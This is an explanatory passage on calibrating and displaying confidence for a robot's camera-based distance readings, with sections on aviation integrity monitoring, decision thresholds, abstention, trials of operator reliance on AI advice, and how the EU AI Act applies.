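Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early October, the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the inquiry. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, it must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. It can also close that analysis without finding a defect. Outsiders can check little of the evidence because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, Land Line found.

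### A precedent from satellite navigation

Aviation already has a procedure for deciding when a position is too uncertain to use. A pilot flying by satellite navigation can't see the position error, so the receiver calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a very small stated probability. The calculation uses the arrangement of the satellites and the assumed error of each signal. Each operation, such as an approach to a runway, has an alert limit, which is the largest error allowed. If the protection level rises above the alert limit, the receiver warns the pilot, who has to navigate another way even though the position may be accurate.

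Receivers can also check satellite signals against one another. Four signals are enough to calculate a position and correct the receiver's clock. A fifth lets the receiver detect an inconsistency, and a sixth can help it identify the faulty signal.

The same quantities exist for a distance report.

| Satellite navigation | Distance report | Robot in low light (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | Reported distance minus true distance | Unknown |
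| Protection level | Reading minus safe-side bound | 0.75 m |
| Alert limit | Reading minus the room needed | 0.2 m |
| Permitted risk of exceeding the protection level | Chance that the true distance is below the bound | 5% |
| Time to alert | Longest permitted delay before a warning | For the designer to set |

Since 0.75 m is more than 0.2 m, the robot should not turn. In good light, the protection level at the same 5% risk is 0.16 m, so the robot may turn. But if the detector misclassifies the dark duct as the lit hall, the software compares 0.16 m with 0.2 m and wrongly permits the turn.

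The alert limit in aviation is fixed for each operation, whereas the robot's spare room changes with every reading. A much bigger difference is the permitted risk, which for a runway approach is around a one in ten million chance of a dangerous error without a warning. Aviation achieves this with redundant satellites, ground monitoring stations and cautious assumptions about error. A robot's designer with 199 test readings can copy the comparison but can't claim anything like that level of safety.

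### How much confidence a turn needs

The 5% risk in that table is arbitrary. The right level depends on how much worse a collision is than a delay. Let p be the probability that the robot has room, C the cost of a collision and D the cost of a delay. Turning now costs (1 − p)C on average, and waiting costs D. Turning is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)C < D, which means p > 1 − D/C.

If a collision is 50 times as bad as a delay, the operator should turn only when the chance of having room is above 98%. At 67%, turning would do as much harm on average as 16.5 delays (0.33 × 50), and would avoid only one.

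The 4.0 m reading in good light also falls just short, because its chance of room is 97.7% before rounding. A reading of 4.01 m would give 98.2%. With 199 test readings, the standard error near 98% is about one percentage point, so an evaluator can't tell these two cases apart. An operator should treat both as borderline.

The operator has several better options than turning at 67%:

- **Add light.** If the lamp reduces the spread to 0.1 m, the new reading will be high enough for the turn about half the time. Using the lamp is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about half a delay.
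- **Back up.** Reaching 98% takes a margin of about 0.95 m beyond the 3.8 m needed, so the robot has to reverse about 0.75 m and measure the movement with its wheels. If it discards the first reading and relies on a new one, it needs a reading of about 5.8 m, because stereo error grows with the square of distance.
- **Approach slowly.** At 2 m, the spread falls to about 0.12 m. The robot can measure the obstacle from there, then reverse until it has room to turn. Going slowly also reduces motion blur and the damage from a collision. If a gentle bump costs only five delays, the threshold falls to 80%, which is still above 67%.

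A second look from the same spot in the same light is less useful, because the two readings are likely to share an error. The formula is also valid only if the delay removes the risk. An operator who waits, learns nothing new and turns anyway loses time and still risks a collision.

### Who sets the costs

Testing the camera can't determine whether a collision is 50 times as bad as a delay. A delay takes up the operator's time, while a collision leaves the owner paying for repairs and could hurt someone working in the tunnel. An operator who earns a bonus for finished inspections might treat a collision as only five times as bad as a delay, and turn when the estimated chance of having room is 80%. A designer who programs the screen to show "Room to turn" above some percentage has also chosen a ratio, perhaps without realising it.

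Pilots who are running late can't relax the alert limit. Similarly, the robot's owner could agree a minimum ratio with the people who would bear the harm, and let operators only raise it. When people may be in the robot's path, the software should block the turn until the operator confirms that the area is clear. Otherwise the formula would weigh an injury against lost minutes. Tesla faces a similar choice with FSD, because the confidence threshold for alerts affects the safety of everyone on the road.

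When a collision is much worse than a delay, the evaluator may also lack the evidence to support the required threshold. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%, and supporting that figure would take about 3,000 independent readings without a failure. An owner who doesn't have that many should require more room or another sensor.

### Updating without flicker

Operators may be slow to adjust their trust even when the display is up to date. Marusich, Files and colleagues, in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, review evidence that people's trust depends heavily on how much they trusted the system a moment earlier, and that it changes less as they gain experience with a steady system. They conclude that trust can lag well behind a change in reliability. Most of the studies they review used systems with constant reliability,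 so the length of the lag is unknown for an operator who drives in and out of the dark. A designer can allow for the lag by marking a change of band with a brief sound or movement on the screen, as well as updating the percentage.

The software should recalculate the distance and the confidence together. If the distance updates first, the operator will still see the lit hall's 98% during the first moments in the duct. At 0.5 m per second, a distance that is one second old can be off by 0.5 m, more than twice the spare 0.2 m. But digits that change many times a second are unreadable, so the screen may have to refresh only twice a second. At that rate, slowing to 0.1 m per second near an obstacle limits movement between refreshes to 5 cm.

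When conditions are near the edge of a band, the displayed confidence can flicker. If the lit hall ends at an exposure of 5 ms and the exposure varies between 4.8 and 5.2 ms, the display will keep switching between the figures for the hall and the dim passage. Using two limits prevents this. The software can move to the dim band as soon as exposure passes 5 ms, but return to the lit band only after exposure has stayed below 4 ms for two seconds. The operator will then be more cautious than necessary for a few seconds when the light improves. Averaging the percentages would be worse, because a figure halfway between 98% and 67% is wrong in both bands.

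### Warning early enough, but seldom

A warning should come early enough for the operator to act on it. Suppose the operator takes 2.5 seconds to notice a warning and respond, the radio link adds 0.5 seconds, and the robot needs 0.2 m to stop. At 0.5 m per second, the warning has to come at least 1.7 m before the point where the robot must have stopped. The robot might give it earlier by using a map that marks the dark duct, or by detecting that exposure has been rising steadily for several metres.

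Cars need far more distance. The drivers in the fog experiment had seven seconds to take over, and a car travelling at 30 m per second covers 210 m in that time. If visibility is 90 m, a detector that waits until the camera loses sight of the vehicle ahead leaves the driver three seconds at most, so the detector has to respond to the fog itself.

But a detector sensitive enough to warn early will also give more false alarms. Suppose conditions are bad for 10 readings in 1,000, and the detector catches 9 of them but also warns on 5% of the good readings. The operator then receives about 50 false warnings and 9 true ones, and will soon learn that most warnings are false. Marusich and colleagues also report that people's trust responds more to a system's failures than to its successes. If operators count false alarms as failures, each one may lower their trust more than a correct warning raises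 it.

A designer could require bad conditions to last a second before the warning sounds. This prevents brief false alarms but leaves the operator one second less to respond. A designer could also make the warning less noticeable, as Tesla did by removing the chime. False alarms are then less annoying, but true ones are easier to miss. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla what trade-offs it observed when it reduced false detections.

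Linking the warning to the operator's action avoids part of this trade-off. The low-light confidence can stay on screen silently while the robot drives straight ahead, and the alarm can sound only if the operator selects a turn when confidence that there is enough room is too low. The software should check this before the wheels move, because the robot must still be able to stop after the alarm. Marusich and colleagues cite recent work in which people adjusted their reliance on a system faster when they received cues at times they seemed to rely on it too much or too little.

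### When to give no distance

Abstention means declining to give a distance because the estimate is too unreliable to use. A wide interval alone doesn't justify abstaining. If the true distance is probably between 1.5 and 6 m, the operator can't turn, but can still extend an arm that needs 1 m. Replacing that interval with "no reading" would withhold useful information.

The software should abstain when no measured error applies, for example when the camera's signals fall outside the calibrated ranges. Without a measured error, even a very wide interval would have no basis for its stated 90%. The software should also abstain when two sensors disagree by more than their known errors can explain and no third sensor can show which is right, because a range covering both readings could still miss the true distance.

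Declining to answer is also better when an interval is valid but too wide to permit any manoeuvre. If the lower bound is 0.4 m and the smallest movement needs 0.5 m, the operator would spend time interpreting a range that doesn't allow any movement. A message to stop and add light is more useful.

Abstaining also has drawbacks. The operator may fall back on judging the gap by eye, from the same dark picture that led the software to abstain. If the software abstains often, operators may stop consulting it. Like missing readings, abstentions can make the average error look smaller, so an evaluator should count them separately in each band.

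The message must not suggest that the way is clear. A blank space where the distance was could mean that the camera can't measure the distance to an obstacle or that there is no obstacle. If the camera can still detect something, the screen can show "Obstacle ahead, distance unknown". If it can't detect anything reliably, the screen should show "View ahead unreliable" and the robot should stop, because there may be an obstacle that the camera can't detect.

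## Testing whether reliance follows reliability

Calibrating the confidence figures and choosing a display doesn't show whether operators will turn when they should. To find out, an evaluator first checks the robot's statements against measured distances without an operator, then tests operators using the display. The order matters because a trial with people can't easily separate their mistakes from errors in the display.

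### Checking the statements at new sites

The evaluator freezes the software and takes the robot to several tunnels that were not used for calibration. In every lighting band and at every range, the evaluator records each interval and each stated chance of having room, then measures the true distance with a laser.

Coverage needs to be calculated separately for each tunnel, because an average can hide a failure in one tunnel, just as it can hide a failure in one lighting band.

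Even if every interval is correct, about one of the 20 combinations of band and range will fail by chance, missing its target by more than two standard errors. The evaluator should therefore repeat a failed combination with fresh readings before recalibrating it.

Any system can pass a coverage test by giving very wide intervals, so the evaluator has to check width too. A standard interval score combines coverage and width. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times any distance by which the true value falls outside the interval, and a lower score is better. The table applies it to the robot's low-light readings, which have an illustrative spread of 0.46 m.

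| Interval around the reading | Coverage | Width | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.31 m | 50% | 0.62 m | 3.4 m |
| ±0.75 m | 90% | 1.5 m | 1.9 m |
| ±1.5 m | over 99% | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |

The evaluator should also check the stated chances of having room against the same measurements. The trial with operators should wait until all these figures are right.

### Setting up the trial

Operators decide whether to turn, with and without the confidence display, in good light and in poor light. Each operator should work under all four combinations, in an order that varies from person to person so that practice doesn't favour any one combination. The evaluator can use a real robot with padded obstacles or recordings of earlier approaches. Either way, the evaluator knows the true distance and the operators don't, so the evaluator can count the safe turns that operators refused.

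Before seeing each report, operators estimate the gap from the camera picture and make a provisional decision. They then see the report and decide again, which lets the evaluator see what the report changed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a similar procedure.

The two-step procedure may also change how operators behave. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on AI advice less when they had to commit to their own answer first. An operator in a real tunnel sees the distance straight away, so some participants should skip the provisional decision. If these participants accept more wrong reports than the others, the two-step results make the display look better than it is.

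### What to record

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of right reports | Share of reports correctly showing enough room on which the operator turned |
| Acceptance of wrong reports | Share of reports wrongly showing enough room on which the operator turned |
| Correct switches | Of the cases where the operator was wrong at first and the report was right, the share in which the operator switched |
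| Correct refusals to switch | Of the cases where the operator was right at first and the report was wrong, the share in which the operator didn't switch |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (reported distance − first estimate) |
| Decision time | Seconds from the report's appearance to the operator's choice |
| Final outcome | Collisions, delays and their total cost |

The first two measures track under-reliance and over-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the two switching measures "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance" and gives formulas for them.

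*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that weight of advice uses a continuous scale to measure how far a person shifts towards the AI's answer, so it suits distances. If an operator first guesses 4.6 m, sees the AI's estimate of 4.0 m and settles on 4.2 m, the weight is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67.

The weight should fall in the dark, but perhaps not by much, because the operator's own estimates get worse too. If the two errors are independent and neither source is biased, the most accurate mix gives the report a weight of

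operator's spread² ÷ (operator's spread² + camera's spread²).

Suppose the operator's spread is 0.8 m in good light and 1.0 m in the dark, while the camera's is 0.1 m and 0.46 m. The best weight on the camera's estimate falls only from 98% to 83%, even though the camera's spread more than quadruples. An evaluator who expected operators to ignore the camera in the dark would wrongly mark them down for over-reliance. In practice, the operator judges the gap from the same camera's picture, so the two sets of errors are probably related. The evaluator can allow for this by finding the weight that would have given the smallest errors in the trial.

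Decision time also needs careful interpretation. Operators who slow down only when confidence is low are probably using the confidence figure, but slowing down on every report may mean the display is hard to read.

### A worked trial with 100 low-light reports

In an example with invented figures, 100 low-light reports all show enough room to turn. The report is usable in the 60 cases where the true gap is at least 3.8 m and unusable in the other 40. Operators see the reports with no confidence display, with a helpful one, and with one that only makes them cautious.

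| Display | Usable reports accepted | Unusable reports accepted | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 80 | 56 |
| Helpful | 45 of 60 (75%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 55 | 75 |
| Cautionary | 33 of 60 (55%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 55 | 51 |

Without reported confidence, operators accept usable and unusable reports at the same rate, so they can't tell them apart. Both displays reduce accepted reports from 80 to 55. With the helpful display, operators give up 3 safe turns and avoid 22 collisions. With the cautionary display, they give up 15 safe turns and avoid 10 collisions, the same result, on average, as discarding 25 accepted reports at random. An evaluator who recorded only acceptance rates would conclude that the two displays worked equally well.

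The cautionary display can still save money when collisions are expensive. If each rejected report causes one delay and each collision costs as much as five delays, the total cost is 180 delays when no confidence is shown, 155 with the cautionary display and 95 with the helpful one. Never turning would cost 100, so the helpful display is slightly better, but only if a collision costs less than 5.5 delays. Operators who use the helpful display are much better at telling good reports from bad, yet they may still turn too often.

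In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to separate these faults. Reliance loss is the performance people lose by accepting too many or too few recommendations, and discrimination loss is what they lose by accepting the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues calculate both by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who uses the same information perfectly but doesn't know the truth in advance.

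In a simplified version for the robot, we assume that the display shows 90% on 50 reports, 45 of which are usable, and 30% on the other 50, 15 of which are usable. A collision again counts as much as five delays.

1. An ideal operator accepts all the 90% reports and none of the others. This leads to 5 collisions and 50 delays, at a total cost of 75 delays.
2. An ideal operator who had to accept 55 reports, as the real operators did, would add five of the 30% reports. The expected result is 8.5 collisions and 45 delays, at a cost of 87.5.
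3. The real operators' decisions cost 95.

The reliance loss is 12.5 delays (87.5 − 75) and the discrimination loss is 7.5 (95 − 87.5). Operators who saw the same percentages but accepted 33 usable and 22 unusable reports would have the same reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 67.5.

The split helps the designer choose a remedy. If people misjudge how often the system is right overall, Guo and colleagues suggest telling them its accuracy on cases held back for testing. If people know the overall accuracy but don't use the information about each case, the researchers suggest stronger incentives, a better display or a procedure that makes people think before accepting the system's answer.

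### Agreement and trust ratings

Agreement is easier to measure than any of this, and Raees and Papangelis found that 8 of the 22 experiments recorded it. But an operator may agree with a report without relying on it. If the operators in the worked trial would have made 40 of their 45 safe turns after looking at the picture alone, the report changed only five of those turns. An operator can also score well by accepting every report when the system is usually right. In the lit hall, an operator who does this without reading the confidence makes the right decision 98% of the time.

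Guo and colleagues point out that defining appropriate reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice can lead to contradictory conclusions. In some experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet most of their losses come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite. The definition also counts all mistakes equally, although some matter much more than others. Rejecting a report that is 69% likely to be right matters little if the operator's own judgement is 68% likely to be right, but a great deal if that judgement is only 50% likely to be right.

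Benk and Sokol object that following advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. An operator who rejects a usable report and switches on the lamp instead may have made a sensible choice, but a trial that offers only "accept" and "reject" would record it as under-reliance. The evaluator should therefore let operators use the lamp or back up, and penalise them for the time it takes. Benk and Sokol also argue that the framework of Guo and colleagues works only when the goals, the options and the downsides of each option are already settled, as they largely are for a turn with an agreed clearance.

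Trust questionnaires don't measure decisions. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 938 people who had watched a short video about facial recognition, used either by police or for payments. The questionnaire uses nine statements about matters such as competence and risk to measure a person's general willingness to trust a technology. Beltrão and colleagues acknowledge that how far this willingness carries over into behaviour "remains uncertain".

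The answer "I trust it completely" is a reasonable first warning of possible overtrust. But a single rating can't show whether an operator trusts the robot's camera less in a dark duct than in a lit hall. Asking more questions may not help much, since Ventura and colleagues found that people struggled to distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or likely accuracy.

A questionnaire is still useful after the decisions for finding out why operators made them. An operator who rejected an estimate reported with 98% confidence may have distrusted the camera or misread the screen, and the two problems need different remedies.

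### Common faults in trials

Many trials contain too few failures to measure how often each operator accepts wrong reports. If reports in good light are right 98% of the time, an operator who makes 50 decisions will see one wrong report on average. With only one wrong report, that operator's acceptance rate for wrong reports can only be 0% or 100%. Showing the same wrong report to 30 operators gives a steadier figure, but only for reactions to that one picture.

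Adding failures makes the system less reliable in the trial than in use, and can also make the displayed percentages wrong. Suppose 45 of the 50 reports marked 90% are usable, and the evaluator doubles the number of unusable ones from 5 to 10. Only 82% of the reports marked 90% are now usable, so operators who trust the display will seem to over-rely on it. It is better to add more low-confidence reports, chosen without regard to whether they are right, because this adds failures while keeping each stated percentage accurate. Operators may still become warier than they would be at work, so another group should see the normal mix.

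Participants often face no penalty for errors. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a mistake would matter, such as when writing an email to a boss, than when little is at stake, such as when judging the mood of a tweet. If the robot's owner considers a collision five times as bad as a delay, participants should lose five times as many points or as much pay for a collision as for a delay.

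Without a record of operators working alone, the evaluator can't tell whether the whole system helps. In the worked trial, the helpful display raised the number of right decisions from 56, when operators saw the distance without confidence, to 75. If operators would have made 72 right decisions from the picture alone, seeing the distance without confidence made them worse, and adding the confidence display led to only 3 more right decisions than they would have made alone. Guo and colleagues describe an arrangement in which participants judge every case unaided, then go through the same cases again with the AI's recommendations. The evaluator must not reveal the true distances between the two rounds.

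Many trials last only one short session. Ventura and colleagues found no steady improvement in people's calibration over 15 cases, but this doesn't show what would happen over 1,500. The trial should run for several weeks and include long spells in constant low light followed by a sudden change, to check whether operators still read the figure.

The participants and the system may also be unrealistic. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. A simulation that scatters its errors at random would represent the robot poorly, because real stereo errors cluster on surfaces such as wet concrete, and experienced operators may learn to recognise them.

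### Linking results to remedies

The table lists patterns that may appear in either stage, with their likely causes. Because these causes are not certain, the evaluator should repeat the relevant part of the test after each change.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage is too low in one lighting band | Pooled calibration, or too few readings in that band | Collect more readings and calibrate the band separately |
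| Coverage is right at old sites and too low at new ones | New surfaces, dust or glare | Calibrate at more sites, and give no confidence in untested conditions |
| Coverage is right, but the intervals are too wide for any turn | The sensor is too imprecise | Add a lamp or another sensor |
| Operators decide the same with and without confidence | They don't notice or understand the figure | Put it beside the distance, explain it and test their understanding |
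| Operators accept fewer right and wrong reports alike | The display works as a general warning | State the chance of having room for the particular turn |
| Operators are more careful in the dark, but can't tell good dark reports from bad | The confidence depends only on the light | Add information about each reading, if it predicts error |
| Operators reject many reports with high confidence | Earlier collisions, or too strict a threshold | Show them the true distance after rejected reports, and agree a threshold |
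| Operators tell good reports from bad, but collide too often | They accept too much risk | Raise the threshold, and block turns below it |
| Decisions improve, but take too long | The screen has too much to read | Show one answer for one agreed limit |
| Trust ratings rise, but decisions don't improve | Operators like the display without using it | Judge the display by decisions |
| The benefit fades after some weeks | Operators have stopped reading the figure | Signal changes of lighting band |

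### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and three of its articles partly overlap with these tests. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. *Article 13*, from the same site, requires them to include "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect the expected accuracy. Where applicable, the instructions must also help deployers interpret the output. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, so for the robot it would usually be the operator's employer.

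The Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider, normally the company that develops the system, to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output and disregard that output when necessary. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Darkness is a foreseeable circumstance for a camera that measures distance, so a single average error for all conditions would probably not satisfy Article 13. A table of error and coverage for each lighting band would be a sensible way to comply. None of the three articles sets a minimum coverage or explicitly requires a confidence figure beside each reading.

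The duty on automation bias also covers less than the trial, since operators who are fully aware of the bias could still accept 32 of 40 unusable reports. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, calls the awareness requirement difficult to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set two dates:

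- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some biometric systems
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

The inspection robot would probably count as machinery, which the amendment moved to a part of Annex I where Articles 13 to 15 don't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, as the testing company Intertek notes in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*.

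Those requirements will cover the robot's distance system only if it is high-risk, which could depend on whether it is a "safety component". The amended definition includes components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. According to the amendment's introductory text, a system meant solely to assist the user has no safety function. A manufacturer might describe the distance display that way, but the robot could still hit a person if the display wrongly showed 4.0 m, so it might qualify as a component whose failure endangers people.
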